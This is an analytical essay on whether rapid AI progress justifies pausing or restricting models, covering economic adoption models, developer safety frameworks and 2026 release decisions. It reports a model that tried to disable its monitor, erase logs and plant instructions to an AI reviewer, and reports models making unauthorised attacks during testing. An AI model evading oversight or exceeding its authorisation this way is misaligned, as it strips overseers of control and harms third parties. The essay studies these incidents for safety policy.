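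Ball also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model, called Hacker-Opus, on 80 sets of tasks where cheating was possible. They then gave it a very hard mathematical proof to write while a monitor watched for a particular cheat. When the model couldn't find an honest solution, it tried to shut down the monitor and erase the log. A separate AI reviewer blocked these commands, so the model tried to slip instructions to the reviewer into its code. It tried to get round its restrictions in 38% of sessions with one prompt and 86% with a more aggressive one, compared with 0% and 2% for the model the researchers had started from. Nobody could have run this experiment on the chatbots of early 2023, so it supports Amodei's claim that a month of safety research is worth more now than it was then.

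Ball objects that all four kinds of work produce knowledge that stays inside the company. She notes that Anthropic published the Hacker-Opus results on a research blog, but its security guide for users of the same coding tool still described attacks as coming only from outsiders. This matters a lot if the extra time is for society to adapt, but hardly at all if it is for making models safer, because a better sandbox works whether or not users have read about it. Amodei claims both benefits and says that public deliberation needs more time, but the four kinds of work are nearly all about making models safer.

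His test also makes timing hard to judge. The closer today's models are to the dangerous ones, the more researchers can learn from them, but the less time they have to use what they learn. He thought 2023 was too early. Someone who repeats that argument every year will eventually be making it when it is too late, and he gives no precise way to tell when the right moment has come.

Other critics think a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, says many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. He also warns that a delay can gain much less time than it seems to. In his group's model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by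 only two or three days. If a developer restricts just one step of its work, progress in the other steps makes up for most of the delay.

The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects slowing down as a remedy. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that the driver can hardly see an outstretched hand. Slowing to 50 km/h would not avert the danger, he argues, so the driver has to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he adds that Anthropic's later commitments made 50 look too generous, and that he should have written 85 km/h.

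Slowing down in fog helps drivers because at a low enough speed a car can stop within the distance they can see. Häggström's driver can see almost nothing, so no speed is safe. Häggström and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how early tests can warn of a dangerous ability. The record is mixed, since AISI's testers could watch models get steadily further through its 32-step network attack but had much less warning on Zero Energy. Models that suspect they are being tested make dangerous abilities harder to detect.

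### When faster progress means slower use

Economists have worked out more exactly when fast improvement is a reason to hold back. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) mathematically models an economy with many sectors. Each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a "disaster" eventually happens, and every sector still using the technology then suffers damage. Some sectors can then switch back to the old technology, but others cannot.

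An imaginary planner decides when each sector should switch. The planner doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but considers it less likely the longer none occurs. In the paper's main example, the planner initially puts the chance that the flaw exists at 20%, and a flaw would take 20 years on average to show up. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimate falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

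Let N and O be what a sector produces each year with the new and the old technology. In slightly simplified notation, the planner should switch the sector to the new technology when

N − O > p × a × k × [ O / (r − g) + (d − 1) × N / (r − G) ]

The left side is the gain from switching today, and the right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. Here p is the current estimate of the probability that the flaw exists, a is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is a flaw, and k is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracketed terms add up the lost output and the damage over all future years. Damage is d times the new technology's output, r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and g and G are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

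The surprising result comes from the last term. Because damage grows along with the technology, a permanent loss gets worse every year, and the closer the growth rate G is to the discount rate r, the less discounting shrinks it. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent net loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth also makes the technology's benefits more valuable, but most of them lie far in the future, and a short delay gives up only the small share that comes early. Faster growth therefore greatly increases the planner's potential loss from getting stuck, while hardly increasing the loss from waiting.

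In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors can't switch back. If the technology grows by 2.6% a year, the planner takes about 40 years to bring it into every sector. If it grows by 3.8%, the planner takes almost 60 years. Adoption starts slowly in both cases and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely.

Faster improvement in a technology leads to slower adoption only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces, the damage grows as the technology improves, and some of the damage is irreversible. Even then, faster improvement can bring forward the first uses, because the new technology surpasses the old one sooner, and it slows adoption only after a certain date. When the damage is smaller than the benefit, Acemoglu and Lensman find that the faster the technology improves, the sooner sectors should adopt it. If nobody knows how large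 the damage would be, any chance that it is large calls for a longer delay.

This result gives the argument from speed a reasonable basis but also limits it. It favours caution for uses where an accident or attack would do irreversible harm that outweighs the benefit. Engineering viruses is the obvious candidate. The result favours quick adoption for most everyday uses, such as drafting letters, where mistakes do little harm.

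The model also covers the use of a technology, not its development. Its planner can decide who uses the technology and when, but can't slow its growth, so its results apply more to gated access than to pacing. Nobody can use the model to calculate how many years to delay AI, because it assumes that the new technology always grows more slowly than the discount rate. Growth of a few percent a year fits that assumption, but capabilities that double within months do not. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting the results, and add that faster adoption might become the best policy if rules or other measures could prevent misuse. Good safeguards are therefore an alternative to delay in their model, as a shorter T is in the calculation above.

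Their model also suggests that, without outside pressure, companies might adopt a technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it does to others. One remedy they examine is a regulatory sandbox, which here lets low-damage sectors use the technology freely while high-damage sectors wait. Fable 5's fallback for questions about biology follows a similar principle.

### When people have to use a model to learn about its harms

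The planner in that model learns about the technology's flaws just by waiting, even if nobody uses it. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the model's result depends mostly on this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls it "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harms show up only when people use the technology. The more people use it, the more likely they are to find the harms.

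Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner decides how widely people may use AI. If AI is harmful, using it may reveal this before the planner decides again in the second period. Gans solves the model both for harms that society can reverse by withdrawing the technology and for harms where any use allowed at the start has to continue.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Each unit of use brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI turns out to be harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first, and a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting a harm that exists. A planner with no way to learn whether AI is harmful should allow it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. The table gives the best amount of use in the first period, calculated from the payoffs in Gans's model, when the chance of harm is just below 25% and when it is just above.

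| How the planner learns | Can use be reversed? | 20% chance of harm | 27% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Either | Full use | None |
| In the laboratory | Yes | Full use | None |
| In the laboratory | No | None | None |
| From use | Yes | Full use | Full use |
| From use | No | 69% | 45% |

When use is reversible and is the only way to learn, even the more worried planner should allow AI everywhere. This planner accepts an expected loss of 0.08 in the first period to learn whether to continue, and that knowledge is worth 0.66 on average. When laboratories can provide the knowledge and use is irreversible, even the more hopeful planner should wait for the laboratory results. This setting is the closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's, and Gans agrees with them about it.

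Much therefore depends on which harms a laboratory can detect. Gans thinks laboratories work well for products that behave in the real world much as they do in a test, such as drugs or building materials, but badly when the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour. In education, for example, AI may discourage students from working by making them harder to assess, but it may also give them new, personalised ways to learn. A short trial could detect the discouragement but miss the new ways of learning. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

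For the dangers that developers restrict most, laboratory testing looks better than learning from use. Testers learned how well GPT-6 Astra breaks into networks without giving criminals access to it. Real use did reveal a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 that tests had missed, but Anthropic could still repair the safeguards because the model ran on its own servers. With biological weapons, learning from use could mean learning from an attack, which no one would accept. Gans's paper is mainly about more familiar harms, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he mentions catastrophic risk chiefly to set it aside.

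His model has no growth rate in it, so it can't directly show whether faster progress should make anyone more careful. But it removes one of the conditions behind Acemoglu and Lensman's result. A developer that delays an AI model because progress is fast should be able to say how it will learn about the model's harms in the meantime. The delay may be worthwhile if tests can reveal them. If only customers can reveal the harm, keeping the model from all of them just postpones the discovery, possibly until the models are more powerful.

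### Releasing models gradually

The bottom row of Gans's table, the most interesting one for AI developers, covers cases where only use can reveal a harm and use is hard to reverse. The best policy there is to let some people use the technology at first and expand access if nothing goes wrong. In the illustration, the more worried planner initially allows 45% of uses. If no harm appears, the estimated chance of harm falls from 27% to 17%, which is low enough to allow the rest.

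Gans made the same case to general readers in Project Syndicate, where he called for more small-scale experiments with AI while it is still possible to limit the damage, and for ways to make adoption more reversible. A developer can do much to keep adoption reversible by running a model on its own servers, as most do, and starting with customers who can report problems. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt at this. With open-weight models, the developer can only decide whether to release the weights, because it cannot recall them afterwards.

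Gradual release can also help people adapt. In June, Amodei argued that the whole world should try as many uses of AI as possible, because that is how society will discover new kinds of jobs. People can't do this with a model they have never seen. In the same essay, he complained that voters and legislators had trouble taking the risks seriously when they could only read predictions about them. By his account, Mythos Preview did more to change minds than years of warnings, although only selected organisations could use it.

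Delaying a release can therefore make the shock larger. Suppose again that capability doubles every six months. If a developer releases a new model every three months, each is about 1.4 times as capable as the last, and users have a chance to get used to it. If the developer keeps working but releases nothing for a year, the public then faces a model four times as capable as the one it knows. To make each step smaller, the developer has to release more often or slow the growth of capability.

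Releasing models in small steps helps only if people learn from one release before the next. A jailbreak may come to light within days, but harm to education or mental health can take years to show. Gans points to social media, where widespread concern about children's mental health arose only after the platforms were everywhere and there was no longer a simple regulatory solution. If a harm takes two years to appear and a developer releases a model every three months, the developer will have released eight more models by the time anyone notices the harm from the first. Gradual release at the present pace therefore offers little protection against slow harms, which strengthens the case for a slower pace, provided that someone is collecting the evidence.

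## How do developers' safety policies take speed into account?

A developer that wants safeguards ready before a model becomes dangerous has to decide in advance what to test for, how often, and what to do if the results are unclear. Most leading developers have published such decisions in a safety policy, also called a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. All three have since revised their frameworks, and fast progress has been a reason both to tighten the rules and to loosen them.

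### How a framework works

Developers start a safety framework with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe, such as a chatbot coaching a novice through making a known virus. They then set a capability threshold on that path. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in that way. Most frameworks also cover cases where a model reaches a threshold before the stronger safeguards are ready. Of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

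OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic training make a known pathogen, and a Critical one could help an expert make a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had. OpenAI later faced this situation in cybersecurity with GPT-6 Astra.

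OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it involves thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to repair. This leaves out most of the slow social harms people fear when they worry that society can't adapt in time. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework because persuasion didn't meet the criteria.

In their simplest form, these policies require a certain safeguard for any model that can do a certain thing, however quickly it was developed. But developers test only occasionally, and their tests are imperfect, so they also need rules about how much a model may change between tests and how much room for error to leave.

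### How often to test, and with what margin

The first frameworks measured change in "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

Anthropic's first policy required new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch improvements from post-training. It also called for tests that would trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute away from the threshold, a buffer somewhat larger than the fourfold gap between tests.

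Anthropic relaxed both rules after about a year. Its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) records that in October 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late. Anthropic concluded that the schedule was making its teams test often rather than well, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It also admitted that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that nobody had the techniques to predict such a buffer with confidence, so it switched to informal estimates. Anthropic thought this posed little risk as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. A sudden jump like the one from 0% to 100% on AISI's Zero Energy network would make them necessary.

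| Framework | When the developer should test or report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | After a twofold rise in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | After a sixfold rise in effective compute, and after three months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, 2024 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements |
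| OpenAI, 2025 | Before releasing any frontier model, and for internal agents that are a substantial advance |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A risk report every three to six months, and extra ones for much riskier or more capable models |

A rule based on effective compute adapts to speed automatically. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months, and if growth speeds up to 81-fold a year, it takes less than four months. A calendar rule doesn't adapt, because six months of post-training can bring a small or an enormous improvement. OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from post-training, so a calendar rule would have been the weaker of the two where a rule was most needed.

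OpenAI gave speed as a reason for changing its tests. In 2025 it wrote that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up. It now relies first on automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability. If a model scores above a preset level, or the results are otherwise worrying, OpenAI's safety group can ask for a "deep dive", such as an experiment in a biology laboratory. This lets OpenAI check many more models, but a quick test can miss things that a slower one would catch. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

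Google DeepMind dealt with speed most directly. The second version of its safety policy, from February 2025, introduced an "alert threshold", a test score at which a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. If progress became too fast for the threshold to give enough warning, the company could test more often or move the threshold. The policy did not specify in advance what rate of progress would be too fast.

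The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes requirements for safety margins and forecasts. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, as METR notes. They must also keep a safety margin that allows for improvements after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that work less well than expected. The margin must be appropriate to the risk, but the code does not specify a number. Signatories must also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and justify the estimate, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

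This is a sensible response to the problem with the sixfold buffer, which nobody could calculate reliably. A developer that writes down a date can later check how far off it was. If its forecast dates keep turning out to be too late, that would be a good reason for a wider margin.

### When tests cannot rule out a danger

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 protections are meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon.

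In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined that the model had passed the threshold that requires them. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that possibility for every earlier model, but could not do so for this one. This is precautionary classification, which means treating a model as dangerous because tests cannot show that it isn't.

Anthropic (2026) later described the difficulty as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work, so Anthropic couldn't argue that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial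 finished.

Under an ordinary threshold rule, a model is restricted only after someone shows that it is dangerous. Anthropic reversed this in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and any doubt counts in favour of safeguards. When the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, this is reasonable, because the developer can run the tests and the people at risk can't.

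When models improve faster than scientists can study them, evidence can justify keeping safeguards but can hardly ever justify removing them. If a trial finds that last year's model was dangerous, this year's probably is too. But a finding that last year's model was harmless is only weak evidence that this year's is, because the new model is more capable.

Something like this seems to have happened with the models of 2025. Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This suggests that the ASL-3 protections may have guarded against an ability that novices could not yet use, although it doesn't prove that the models gave no help, and one trial can't cover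 every route to a weapon. But the result came out about nine months after Opus 4 launched, when Anthropic had already moved on to Opus 4.6, so it was little use for deciding whether to relax the protections on the latest model.

A needless restriction matters more when it blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 on the company reasonable, but that doesn't account for the burden on a biologist whose questions the classifier flags.

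Precaution had another drawback. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. It restricted its own model because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold, but that uncertainty was a weak argument for getting others to restrict theirs.

Anthropic didn't apply the same standard everywhere. Its AI R&D-4 threshold covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what the threshold would have required. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

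### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version, a complete rewrite, removed this commitment. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of others, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

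The main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this has not yet happened. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was not currently possible. It also complained that governments had been slow to act despite rapid advances in AI.

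Rapid progress was therefore not the main reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it did make the rest of the policy vaguer. Anthropic says AI is developing too rapidly for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe instead of a fixed list of measures. This is more flexible and probably more honest about what anyone knows, but outsiders will find it harder to show that Anthropic's argument was too weak than that its test was three days late.

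The old promise was less firm than it looked because it included an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace this clause through the earlier versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published with the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 it applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was on track to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will add to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

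Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. A pause would also have required a sacrifice, making it stronger evidence than a written report that the company took the danger seriously. Still, they had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody expects the company to keep. They also point out that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force it to stop. Faster progress makes this problem worse, since thresholds arrive closer together and more is at stake in each decision about them.

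Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one past its threshold for automated AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but doesn't commit to it.

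The rewrite also left out cybersecurity, the field with the strongest evidence of fast and dangerous progress. The old policy had no formal cyber threshold, but it listed cyber operations as an ability under active assessment. The new policy removed that entry and added no threshold. Anthropic's cyber restrictions on Fable 5 therefore did not come from a threshold in this policy.

Anthropic replaced the old commitments with regular risk reports, which also cover some models that only its staff can use. In the first report, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR put the burden of proof on the developer, but such an unfavourable review does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

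### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its requirements in a field if it can rigorously confirm that another company has developed or released a model with High or Critical abilities in that field and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support that claim.

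This clause makes some sense, because if criminals can already download an equally capable model, a strict classifier on OpenAI's servers mostly hinders honest users. Faster progress makes the clause more important, because rivals catch up sooner. If open-weight models keep catching up in cyber skills as quickly as AISI found, OpenAI might well point to a comparable model with few safeguards within about half a year of a release.

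The argument is much weaker for models that cause harm by themselves, because one company's badly behaved agents don't make another's safer, and the damage from both adds up. The condition about overall risk should rule out a relaxation in such cases, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition holds. Being more protective than the least careful company in the industry is also a low standard.

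### Thresholds for speed itself

Both companies use speed to define the danger from automated AI research. OpenAI would count a model as Critical if it were a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produced new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. OpenAI calls this second test a lagging indicator. If the faster pace had to last three months, for example, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

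Anthropic set its threshold lower, at a doubling. The pace of improvement in its models must be twice what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

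In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this definition to exclude cases where, for example, AI tools double the speed of research but a chip shortage halves it, leaving the pace of progress unchanged. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and in such a case there is no acceleration to continue. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but if the shortage then ended, the pace could double almost at once, and the threshold would have given no warning.

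Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat a plainly risky model as if it had crossed a threshold even when it technically had not. Anthropic's record partly supports both predictions. The company abolished its AI R&D-4 threshold as it became hard to rule out that a model had crossed it, and it applied protections to Opus 4 before knowing whether they were required.

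The doubling was hard to measure. Anthropic reported in August that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR saw the unredacted figures and calculated a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a rule that depends on the difference needs a margin or a presumption about whether the threshold has been crossed.

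Anthropic's policy allows it to count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it observes. On 10 November, it stated in a document for investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it noticed a previous significant acceleration only afterwards. That gives Anthropic good reason to rely on forecasts, but outsiders can't assess this one because the company didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, or when.

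Fast progress led Anthropic to apply this threshold early, though elsewhere in the same policy the company gives fast progress as its reason for leaving tests and safeguards unspecified. But crossing the threshold has modest consequences. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for signs of trouble, to pursue ambitious security research, and to get outside reviews of its risk reports. The policy doesn't automatically require the company to slow down.

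Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. He described the company's new restrictions as voluntary first steps that he hoped to formalise over time. Two days later, Anthropic still listed the July version of its safety framework as current. While that version remains current, Anthropic can end the pause without amending the framework.

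## How have developers justified delaying or limiting their models?

Anthropic's November pause depends on the company's own judgment, as do most of the restrictions of 2026. Among the main cases, only OpenAI's handling of its Astra model followed at least partly from a threshold in a published framework. In the others, a developer or the US government decided case by case. In April Anthropic was worried about what one model could do, and by November it was also worried about how fast all models were improving.

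### Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers found them. The partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco, according to ARI, an American advocacy group. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received the preview.

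Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its capabilities. The model had found previously unknown flaws in major software, some of them decades old, and had exploited several. Within days of the announcement, senior US financial officials met the heads of large banks to discuss it. Anthropic's framework had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so nothing obliged the company to hold the model back. ARI praises the decision but points out that the next developer might decide differently.

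ARI also reports that Anthropic's chief science officer said these abilities did not come from special training. The model was better than its predecessors in many areas, including hacking. This is further evidence that dangerous cybersecurity abilities grow along with general ones.

The speed of AI progress also mattered to the design of Glasswing. Defenders needed a head start because other companies would soon have similar models, within weeks or months by ARI's estimate. This kind of restriction loses most of its value once a rival releases an equally capable model, even if defenders haven't finished their repairs.

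The public waited about two months for a model of Mythos's class. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which has classifiers for the dangerous subjects, and kept Mythos itself behind gated access. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this launch.

### Fable 5 and the US government

Three days later, on 12 June, the government issued a directive barring anyone who was not a US citizen from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, on grounds of national security. Anthropic had no way to separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone, as the Center for AI Safety recounts.

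The reason for the suspension was again the model's capability, together with a failed safeguard. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software flaws. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other public models did. If so, the suspension protected very little, because attackers could have used those models instead.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. By then, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*), and the government had approved the model. In a letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly said that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

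Blocking 99% of attempts is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice attempts are not independent, and Anthropic can close the account of anyone who keeps failing. A more serious limit is that the figure covers only one technique and doesn't show how well unreported techniques would work. Still, that technique was the reported reason for the suspension, so a fix for it was a sensible reason to end the suspension.

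In the same fortnight, Anthropic was publicly arguing that fast AI progress justified slowing down. According to The Next Web, the company published a paper on 5 June calling for a coordinated slowdown among leading developers, released Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark, on 9 June, and on 10 June Amodei complained that AI was moving at a "lightning pace" while policy moved slowly. The paper asked all the leading companies to slow down and did not promise that Anthropic would do so alone, so the release was less inconsistent with it than it looks. In June, the limits on Fable 5 that got the government involved were about specific dangers, and the argument about speed had not yet delayed a model.

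### GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI showed its GPT-5.6 series to a small group of trusted partners and postponed the wider release because the government had asked it to. Of the three models, only the largest, Sol, was more capable than anything OpenAI had released before. The government was reportedly worried about cybersecurity, as it had been with Fable 5, so this was another restriction based on level of capability.

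OpenAI complied but said it did not want government control of access to become the norm. It called the limited preview a short-term step and said the series had the company's strongest safeguards so far. OpenAI released Sol to the public in July, after the Trump administration approved it. The White House was still developing a systematic procedure for such approvals, so OpenAI could hardly have known in advance what Sol needed to do to pass.

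Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that Sol was one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July, during OpenAI's own testing rather than a customer's use. The other model that played a key role had never been released, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. A staggered public release does not prevent this kind of accident.

### The pauses after the July incidents

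OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened. It then stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and resumed the work in stages as each part met stricter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release.

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models acted without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. It stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and for several weeks stopped training unreleased models in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its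 sandboxes. By 1 September most of the training had resumed, but some of the riskiest environments remained on hold until they had a manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This is a good way to run a pause, because the people who want it to end have to do the work that ends it. It would be even better if outsiders could see the criteria.

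These pauses are easier to justify than most of the others. The models had already broken into other people's systems and the developers' controls had failed to stop them, so nobody had to forecast what a model might do. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts welcomed the pauses and the new controls, though some wanted more.

### Astra

Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the two-week pause that followed applied to some of its training. Astra's test results then gave OpenAI a second reason for delay. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, states that after several days of evaluations the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. For cybersecurity, that threshold is roughly the ability to attack well-defended systems in new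 ways without human help. The classification was precautionary, like Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 a year earlier.

OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The company voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios.

Eleven days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account that added the speed of progress to its reasons. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and says that "rapid progress in our internal research" had made the work on safeguards more urgent. It also disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence that the models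 behaved as intended.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Yet a spokesperson said two weeks later that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". Both statements can be true if the incident triggered the pause and Astra's results would have required stronger safeguards anyway. Still, the two statements make it hard to tell how much of the delay OpenAI would have accepted without the embarrassment of the attack. Fortune describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety.

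The argument from speed applies best to the large run that OpenAI held back. OpenAI could test Astra but not the future versions that the run was meant to produce, so it had to judge from the trend how capable they might be. It had also just seen its controls fail with weaker models. It was therefore reasonable to wait for better controls before making a stronger model, even without measuring what that model could do.

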